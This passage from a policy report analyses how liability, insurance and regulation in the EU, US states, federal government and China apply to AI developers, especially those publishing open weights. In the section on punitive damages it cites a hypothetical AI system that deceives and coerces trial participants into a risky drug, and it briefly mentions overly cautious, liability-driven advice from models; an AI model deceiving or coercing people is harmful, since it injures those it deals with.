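Choi likens special treatment for open source to the abandoned immunity of charities. An earlier paper by Choi, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), examined donated food and blood. Judges traditionally gave no weight to whether a donation was charitable, and contaminated food is just as harmful when it is free. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 federal statute, for instance, shields people who donate food in good faith, unless they were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm.

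Something similar could work for small, non-commercial AI developers. It would protect the student from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes, while the foundation would still be liable if it had ignored its own tests. It is much harder to see why a company that spent heavily to train a model and released it to win customers should get the same protection.

### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil wants to increase developers' liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the fact that developers create risks for other people and don't bear the cost. Governments can address this kind of problem with a tax on carbon emissions because every ton does about the same damage. The risks of AI models vary too widely for such a tax, but courts can make a developer pay once a model has hurt someone. Weil thinks strict liability would be easier to apply than negligence,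 since a court wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. It would also give developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas negligence mostly requires them to take established ones.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. Take the earlier example of a developer that spends $5 million on tests and then releases a model with $10 million of remaining expected harm and $60 million of benefits to other people. Suppose the developer itself earns $12 million from the release. Under negligence law, it owes no damages because it was careful, so it comes out $7 million ahead after paying for the tests. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $10 million in damages and so lose $3 million. It would therefore not release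 the model, and society would forgo a net gain of $57 million.

This problem is especially bad for open models, because a developer that gives its model away usually captures less of the benefit than one that charges for access. Weil argues that governments should reward beneficial AI directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a $10 million grant would be enough. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could target such subsidies well, given how many uses a general model has. A grant for one release is simpler than a subsidy for each useful thing a model does, but officials would have to estimate the model's benefits before anyone had used it.

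He also objects that the developer of a general model can't foresee every way people might misuse it. Liability for a misuse that nobody could have foreseen can't lead the developer to guard against that misuse specifically, and only makes every release more expensive.

A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. He asks whether a rule that covers carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid would also cover finding flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. I think this is his weaker objection, since legislatures often draw rough lines, and companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra protection. His stronger objection is that dangerous capabilities may soon be common. Releasing another capable hacking model might then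 help defenders more than attackers, but strict liability would still discourage the release.

### Harms too large to pay for

Any kind of liability works badly when the possible harm is much larger than the developer's wealth. If a firm is worth $2 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, society's expected loss is $1 billion. The firm can't lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million.

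Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk, saving society $500 million and the firm $10 million. If the precaution costs $50 million, society would want the firm to take it, but a firm that cared only about money would not.

Negligence can give the firm a somewhat stronger incentive to reduce risk than strict liability. Under strict liability, halving the risk would only halve the firm's $20 million expected liability, because it would still lose everything if the disaster happened, so it would pay up to $10 million for the precaution. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the whole $20 million, so the firm would pay up to that amount. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer chooses between a release with a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Under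 strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to pick the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, picking the safer release might persuade a jury that it took care.

A claim large enough to bankrupt a firm can also make it more reckless while the case is pending. A firm that is likely to lose everything anyway may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it.

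Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

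Existing law is an obstacle to the punitive damages in Weil's example. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are wary of awards many times larger than the actual harm. The award in the example is 200 times larger. Legislatures or state courts could change some of these rules, but an award of that size would still bankrupt the example's $2 billion firm.

The scheme also works only if small accidents happen before large ones. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Open weights make accidents harder to trace. If a hospital can't prove which model its attacker used, a court can't make anyone pay damages for the larger attack that might have happened.

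Economic theory partly supports Weil. In a model published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that making AI companies pay damages above the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off, but that regulation can work better against extreme risks. Weil accepts that tort law cannot address some harm from open release. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI rushes out a system to stay ahead, and that system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that, and Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open release may be justified.

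### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. The notice for a February talk at Harvard (2026) lists this as part of his framework. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up enough money instead.

In theory this solves the insolvency problem, because the developer pays for the risk in advance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, $100 billion of cover would cost the invented firm $1 billion, and halving the risk would save it $500 million. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, halving the risk would save the firm $50 million in premiums, on top of the $10 million it already stood to save.

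| Rule | Most the firm would pay to halve the risk |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $10 million |
| Negligence, if the precaution counts as reasonable care | $20 million |
| Strict liability, $10 billion of compulsory cover | $60 million |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of compulsory cover | $500 million |

The last rule would give the firm the same incentive as society, but an insurer is unlikely to promise $100 billion for one model. The firm also couldn't easily pay a $1 billion premium out of a total value of $2 billion. In effect, the rule would ban the release. That may be the right result for a model this dangerous, but only if someone has estimated the 1% risk correctly, and insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

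Open weights make a model even harder to insure. If a hosted model starts causing claims, the insurer can demand a fix or refuse to renew the policy unless the company withdraws the model. After an open release, people can keep misusing their copies for years, whatever the insurer demands. The same model could also cause thousands of losses at once, the kind of risk insurers find hardest to spread.

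Compulsory insurance could also favour the largest companies. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, warns in Reason that AI firms may be unable to get liability insurance, and that the richest could cover their own losses while new competitors might not be able to.

Insurance also matters in the debate over smaller injuries. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, wants manufacturers and deployers to pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that many injured people already have health insurance. If the company's insurer covers the same injuries, the public pays for that cover a second time through higher prices. Both arguments concern products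 that people buy. The developer of a free model can't recover the cost of liability through the model's price, so it would have to recover it from some other business or stop giving models away.

### Rewards for secrecy

Nobel and colleagues argue that current law may reward the wrong kind of openness. Disclaimers, the difficulty of tracing harm and limits on claims for financial loss protect a developer that publishes a powerful model's weights, so the kind of release that is hardest to undo may carry the least legal risk. But a developer that publishes its safety tests, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) or operating records gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

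The argument about weights is stronger for thefts from bank accounts than for the hospital patient's death, where the family has a better claim. The argument about disclosure is harder to answer, because a developer that wrote down what it knew is easier to sue than an equally careless one that didn't.

The same incentive affects whether a developer looks for risks at all. Ramakrishnan observes that regulators can require chemical and car makers to test their products or report dangers, while AI developers face much weaker pressure of this kind. The public also depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their models can do, because so much of the expertise is inside these companies. Strict liability would help only partly. Victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness, but evidence that the model could cause harm would hurt the company more in court, and evidence that the company knew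 of the danger could still lead to punitive damages.

One remedy is to protect candid developers. Nobel and colleagues suggest safe harbours for the disclosures that outsiders need to audit a model, and tougher rules for reckless distribution. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a more generous deal, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as independent audits and disclosure. Full immunity seems excessive, since the hospital patient's family would get nothing even if the audit had found the danger. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using a company's safety research to prove that it was careless. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs made after an accident, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

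Ramakrishnan instead considers penalizing developers that don't disclose harms. A developer that negligently hurt someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for skipping a precaution that a comparable developer took. That would put pressure on open developers to test maliciously fine-tuned versions of their models, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b.

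Even so, he doubts that any such change would fully counteract the incentive not to look for risks. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone gets hurt.

### Has liability changed any release?

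There is little public evidence that liability has led a frontier developer to publish, delay or withhold a model's weights. Most claims about its effect are predictions. For example, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* warned that the bill's combination of precaution and liability would gradually phase out open release. The governor vetoed the bill, so this prediction was never tested.

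Developers have continued to publish powerful models even though ordinary negligence law already applies to them in the United States. This suggests that the current threat of lawsuits isn't enough to stop open release, though it doesn't show what a stricter rule would do. Z.ai said it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety work. Legal advice may have influenced other decisions, but companies rarely publish it.

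Some evidence suggests that liability affects how companies design their models. Ramakrishnan points to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, in which the company tells Claude that people benefit from frank information rather than "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Anthropic evidently sees such caution as a real temptation. Hyperdimensional is more sceptical that liability influences companies when the risks are catastrophic, and argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs instead of spending money to prevent them.

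The clearest evidence comes from the vaccine industry. Ramakrishnan cites research by law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that protecting manufacturers from liability revitalised the American vaccine market. Congress also set up a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault, and finances it with a tax on each dose. A similar fund for open models would need a different source of money, because a free download has no sale to tax.

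## What do AI and product laws require of open models?

Legislatures have dealt with frontier models through two kinds of law. Product liability laws let people injured by defective products claim compensation. Safety and transparency laws require developers to test their models, document them or report accidents, and let officials fine those who don't. The European Union has both kinds, and each eases the rules for some open developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety and transparency laws for frontier models, while the White House relies on voluntary testing.

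### Europe's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from their defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly counts software as a product, which American courts have not settled. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses don't count. In the hospital attack, the patient's family would have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers. The hospital couldn't claim for its lost income, and neither could someone whose bank account the attacker had emptied.

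The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, pre-publication text) doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people write or share non-commercially. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, uploading software to an open repository isn't commercial in itself. Charging for the software is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security or compatibility.

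Openness alone does little to exempt a model from the directive. The directive covers only products supplied through a commercial activity, so a program that a hobbyist gives away would fall outside it even if the code were secret. The Swiss consortium's model is probably outside it too. A company that publishes weights to attract customers has a much weaker case for exemption, because the directive covers commercial supply even when the product is free. The recitals give the example of products handed out in a sponsorship campaign, which is close to the American rule on free shampoo samples. No court has yet decided whether giving away a model to sell cloud computing counts as a commercial activity, but it very likely does.

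A developer might also argue that a file of weights isn't software. The recitals count AI systems as software but exclude mere information, including "the mere source code of software", and weights do nothing until someone runs them with a suitable program. But any downloaded program also does nothing until a computer runs it, and the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software would be pointless if downloads could never be products.

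The new rules apply to products first placed on the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, regardless of when an accident happens. The original text left out 9 December itself by mistake, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both available before 9 December, so they will probably stay under the old directive of 1985, which was written for physical goods. A substantially modified version released later would count as a new product.

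National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only two in early November, but it listed Lithuania as unfinished even though the Lithuanian parliament had passed its law in June. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

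These delays matter because people generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Judges should read existing law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not help someone whose national law doesn't treat software as a product.

### Is a model defective if a criminal uses it?

A product is defective under the directive if it isn't as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect. This looks better for victims of misuse than the American test applied in the Oklahoma City case. That test was based on what the fertilizer's users would expect, and the plaintiffs lost under it. The patient's family could argue that the public expects a model not to plan an attack on a hospital for anyone who asks.

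The developer would reply that nobody can expect this of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. It could add that courts look at "reasonably foreseeable use". The recitals extend this to some misuse, but their examples are a child and a machine operator who loses concentration. Another recital, about obvious malfunctions, refers to lawful behaviour. The developer probably has the better argument, although the directive doesn't rule out the family's claim.

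The family would do better to look for a defect in the software the attacker broke into. Under the recitals, if a criminal exploits a security flaw that made a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the product's maker still owes full compensation. So the company that sold the hospital a badly secured records system may be easier to sue than the company whose model found the flaw.

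Claims about bad advice or faulty decisions by a model fit the directive more easily, and its rules of evidence favour the injured person. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Germany's new act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers. A model's developer might therefore have to hand over its test results in a lawsuit against a firm that built a product on the model.

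None of this helps a family that can't identify the model, which is a common problem with open weights.

Openness could also reduce a commercial developer's liability for defects that arise after release. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arises after its product reaches the market, but it can be if it still controls the product, for example because it can supply updates. The host of a closed model keeps that control for as long as the service runs. The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version but can't install it on anyone's computer, so it could argue that its responsibility for later defects ended when people downloaded the weights. It would still be responsible for a fault that was already in the weights at release.

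Not knowing about a defect is a weaker defence here than in American negligence law. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, but the standard in the recitals is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A developer that skipped its safety tests therefore can't use this defence if a competent tester would have found the problem. Countries can also remove the defence. Finland's draft law omits it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in August 2026.

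### Who pays when a firm builds on an open model?

Suppose a firm builds a medical app on an open model, and a fault in the model leads the app to recommend a dangerous dose, causing a patient €300,000 of harm. As the app's manufacturer, the firm is liable for the full amount, because its liability includes harm from a defective component it chose to build in.

If the model came from a non-commercial project, the directive lets the patient sue the firm but not the project. The recitals state this explicitly for open-source software. If a company had supplied the model commercially, that company would be liable too. The patient could claim the full €300,000 from either, and whichever paid could try to recover some of it from the other under national law.

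An "as is" licence wouldn't affect the patient's claim, since the directive forbids contracts that limit liability to an injured person. It might still matter when the two companies argue over who bears the cost. The directive specifically allows a small software company's business customers to waive their right to recover money from it. Freeman and colleagues found that Germany and Slovakia had left this rule out of their drafts. Germany's government thought ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements. The rule should make it easier for start-ups to offer open models, but the firms that use them then carry the whole risk.

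If the model's developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue whoever imported the model, or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The German parliament has asked the government to consider making these representatives carry insurance, according to A&O Shearman.

Someone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect, but this could be hard with a neural network because fine-tuning may change behaviour in unexpected places.

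Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it in its risk assessment. OpenAI tested what would happen if someone fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, so on a literal reading, a company that sold such a version might not count as its manufacturer. A court may well avoid this odd result, since under the recitals, any change to a product's risk profile is substantial. In any case, an anonymous person who uploads a version without safeguards, for no commercial purpose, isn't a manufacturer under the directive.

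The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). People whom the product rules don't help, such as those harmed by a non-commercial model or victims of bank fraud, must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law.

### Which AI Act duties do open models escape?

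The EU's AI Act regulates developers before any harm occurs. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion weights, so every frontier model easily qualifies.

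The company that places such a model on the EU market is its "provider", even if it is based elsewhere and gives the model away. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

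Developers of open models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The summary discloses much less than a strict open-source release would require, but more than many open-weight developers would disclose voluntarily.

The exemption from appointing a representative could also affect product liability. A victim who can't realistically sue a Chinese or American developer may be able to sue its EU representative, so the exemption could leave the victim with fewer parties to sue.

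To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and architecture, and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Many "open" licences fail this test. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require special permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences include such a user threshold. Safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory, so a ban on building weapons needn't disqualify a model.

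### When does making money forfeit the exemption?

A developer also loses the exemptions if it makes people pay for the model, directly or indirectly. The guidelines give several examples:

- The model is free for academics, but businesses must pay.
- Users have to buy support or training to get access.
- The model is available only on the developer's own website, which charges for access or shows advertisements.
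- Users must hand over personal data for anything other than security.

A developer can publish its weights and also sell support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can use the free model without buying anything.

A company can therefore count as open-source under the AI Act and commercial under the Product Liability Directive. If it publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and sells optional hosting, it can keep its AI Act exemptions, but the free release may still be part of a commercial activity, which would make the company liable for defects. The difference makes some sense, because the AI Act exemption is meant to reward transparency, while the directive is meant to compensate injured people, whose losses are the same however the manufacturer makes its money.

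### Why does the exemption end at systemic risk?

The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk". These are models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could therefore do widespread damage to health, security or society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable or influential.

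The Commission reasons that open release may justify exempting a developer from transparency paperwork, but doesn't make a dangerous model safe. So the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

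The Act doesn't prohibit open release above the threshold, but these duties last for the model's whole life, and an open developer will find them hard to meet after release. It can keep studying the model, but it can dependably reduce the risk only before publication, and reporting incidents is harder without user logs.

The developer of a model that exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't have the highest capabilities. This could help developers of open models that lag several months behind closed ones, since the Commission accepts that the standard rises as the frontier advances. The developer has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission reviews it. Even good safeguards don't count as a reason for exclusion.

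Compute is a poor measure of danger in some cases, such as distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. The Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly available, but not the computation used to train the first model. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then 10^24 to generate outputs and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model falls far below the threshold even if it is nearly as good. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to become aware of it.

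### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Most people who fine-tune an open model take on none of these duties. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

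Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a company uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. The company becomes a provider. Because the original model had systemic risk, the new version is presumed to have it too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. For models without systemic risk, a new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

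Someone who spends 10^21 FLOP removing the same model's refusals uses one thirty-thousandth of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold, but may increase the risk more than the larger modification did. The threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat this person as a provider. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and says that most fine-tuning will not make someone a provider.

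The guidelines justify the high threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. The original developer of an open model with systemic risk would therefore have to assume that people will remove the refusals, and assess the model accordingly. It seems right to put this duty on the developer, who knows the model best, since the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous.

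A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If another firm still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that firm becomes the provider.

### What can the Commission do about an open model?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and have a model recalled from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory could face a fine that is large relative to its income. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

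Once the weights are public, a recall can only stop the developer from distributing more copies. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, reserving its formal powers for those that don't cooperate.

These fines go to public funds, not to victims. But a violation of the AI Act could help an injured person win a product liability claim, because under the directive courts presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Courts will have to decide whether the AI Act's duties for models count as such rules.

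### What did open developers fear in California's SB 1047?

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than any state law passed since. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or enabling "critical harm", and not release any that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure.

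Open developers worried most about being responsible for other people's versions of their models. The bill would have required them to take care over "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and versions that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. If someone spent a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals, the original developer would still have been partly responsible for the result. Only someone who made a much larger modification would have become responsible as a developer. The EU's one-third rule divides responsibility in a similar way.

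The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. This would have been impossible for published weights, but in the final text legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. They also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which reflects a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations, with penalties tied to the cost of training the model, but victims would still have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

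So the bill would have made some open releases unlawful, but not all. A developer whose own tests showed that a fine-tuned version could help cause a disaster would have had to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that still worked after fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law based on models' size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

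### What do the newer state laws require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, dropped the duty not to release a dangerous model. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

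SB 53 treats open and closed models alike for most purposes. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the same reporting duty as launching a chatbot. The framework that the law requires must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but this doesn't prevent the developer from publishing weights. Developers have to report only the incidents they discover, and the developer of an open model will discover fewer than the developer of a closed one.

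New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

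Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Audits could make it harder for a developer to publish a model without doing the tests it had promised. But a yearly audit may happen months after the weights are published, too late to prevent a bad release.

These three laws require developers to make disclosures and file reports, and the Illinois law also requires audits. None of them makes a developer compensate people for someone else's misuse of its model, but plaintiffs could still cite a developer's published framework against it in a lawsuit.

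The revenue threshold may also unintentionally help open developers. A company that gives away its best model may earn much less than one that sells access to a similar model, so it is more likely to avoid the heavier duties. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance, but not to how much harm a freely downloadable model could cause.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warned that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", beyond which open developers face unclear liability for what strangers do with their models. This warning fits SB 1047 better than the laws that followed it. The essay also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations, share the results and document their reasons for releasing a model. These requirements are in some ways heavier than SB 53's,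 but they don't make developers guarantee how other people will behave.

### Why did the White House exempt open weights from testing?

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told American companies at a closed meeting that the programme wouldn't cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt too, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

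From a safety point of view this looks backwards. Testing before release is most valuable for a model that the developer can't take back.

The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that open models improve security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

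The exemption's effect is probably modest. A voluntary programme couldn't have forced Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, to submit its weights in advance, and American officials can test any open model once it is public. American developers of open models could also request outside tests without the programme. But the exemption removes some of the pressure to do so, and leaves sellers of closed models under more scrutiny than companies that publish comparable weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say over safety reviews. It is unclear whether the regulator would cover open models.

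### What would the bills in Congress change?

Of two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would expand it by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers under federal law for defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights, which would weaken "as is" licences. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would remove one obstacle to suing a company like Z.ai, although collecting any damages could still be difficult.

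Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead create a safe harbour. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their AI products made when used by professionals such as doctors or lawyers. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about the model and its design, and keep it up to date. They wouldn't have to release the weights. An open developer might find the disclosure easier, but the bill wouldn't protect it from a lawsuit by the hospital patient's family, because a criminal who attacks a hospital isn't a professional serving a client.

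Like all bills in the current Congress, these lapse if they haven't passed by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Does Chinese law favour open developers?

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory that only publishes weights can therefore argue that it is exempt, although the rules don't explicitly exempt open source. This argument is of little use to companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which must follow the rules for their public chatbots. Draft AI laws written by Chinese legal scholars would reduce the liability of open-source developers, but they have no legal force.

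| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | What openness changes | Must developers compensate victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to new products from 9 December | Excludes non-commercial open-source software | Yes, if the product is defective |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | Removes some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk | No |
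| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have left developers partly responsible for cheap modifications | No new right for victims to sue |
| California SB 53 | In force | Almost nothing | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Almost nothing | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Almost nothing | No |
| White House testing programme | Voluntary | Exempts open weights | No |
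| AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would weaken "as is" licences | Yes, for defective products |
| RISE Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | May make disclosure easier | Would limit some claims |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | No explicit exemption | Leave this to other laws |

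## Can publishing weights be unlawful in itself?

A developer that carelessly publishes a dangerous model can't be sued for negligence if nobody ever gets hurt. But other laws can make the publication itself unlawful, whatever people later do with the model. In New Jersey, for example, it has been a crime since 2018 to give digital instructions for 3D-printing a gun to anyone who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, even if the recipient never prints anything.

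Copyright and export control are the most likely legal obstacles to publishing model weights. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech may limit the government's power to restrict publication.

### Do weights contain copies of the training data?

Developers copy huge numbers of books, songs and pictures to train a model. That copying may or may not be legal, but it happens before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. For an open developer, it also matters whether the weights still contain any of those works. Models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. If the weights contain a song's lyrics in this way, a court could treat the weights file as a copy of the lyrics, much as an MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though it consists only of numbers.

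Open release would then be much riskier than hosting. A host sends users only the model's answers and can block any that contain the lyrics. A developer that publishes the weights gives a copy to everyone who downloads them, which can mean millions of copies a month.

Two European courts disagreed about this within days of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over German lyrics that ChatGPT could recite. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and thought it didn't matter exactly how memorisation works. European law lets companies copy works to analyse them by computer, which is called text and data mining. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that this exception covered assembling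 the training data but not memorising the lyrics in the model.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights don't contain or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents this ruling and the German one as directly contradictory.

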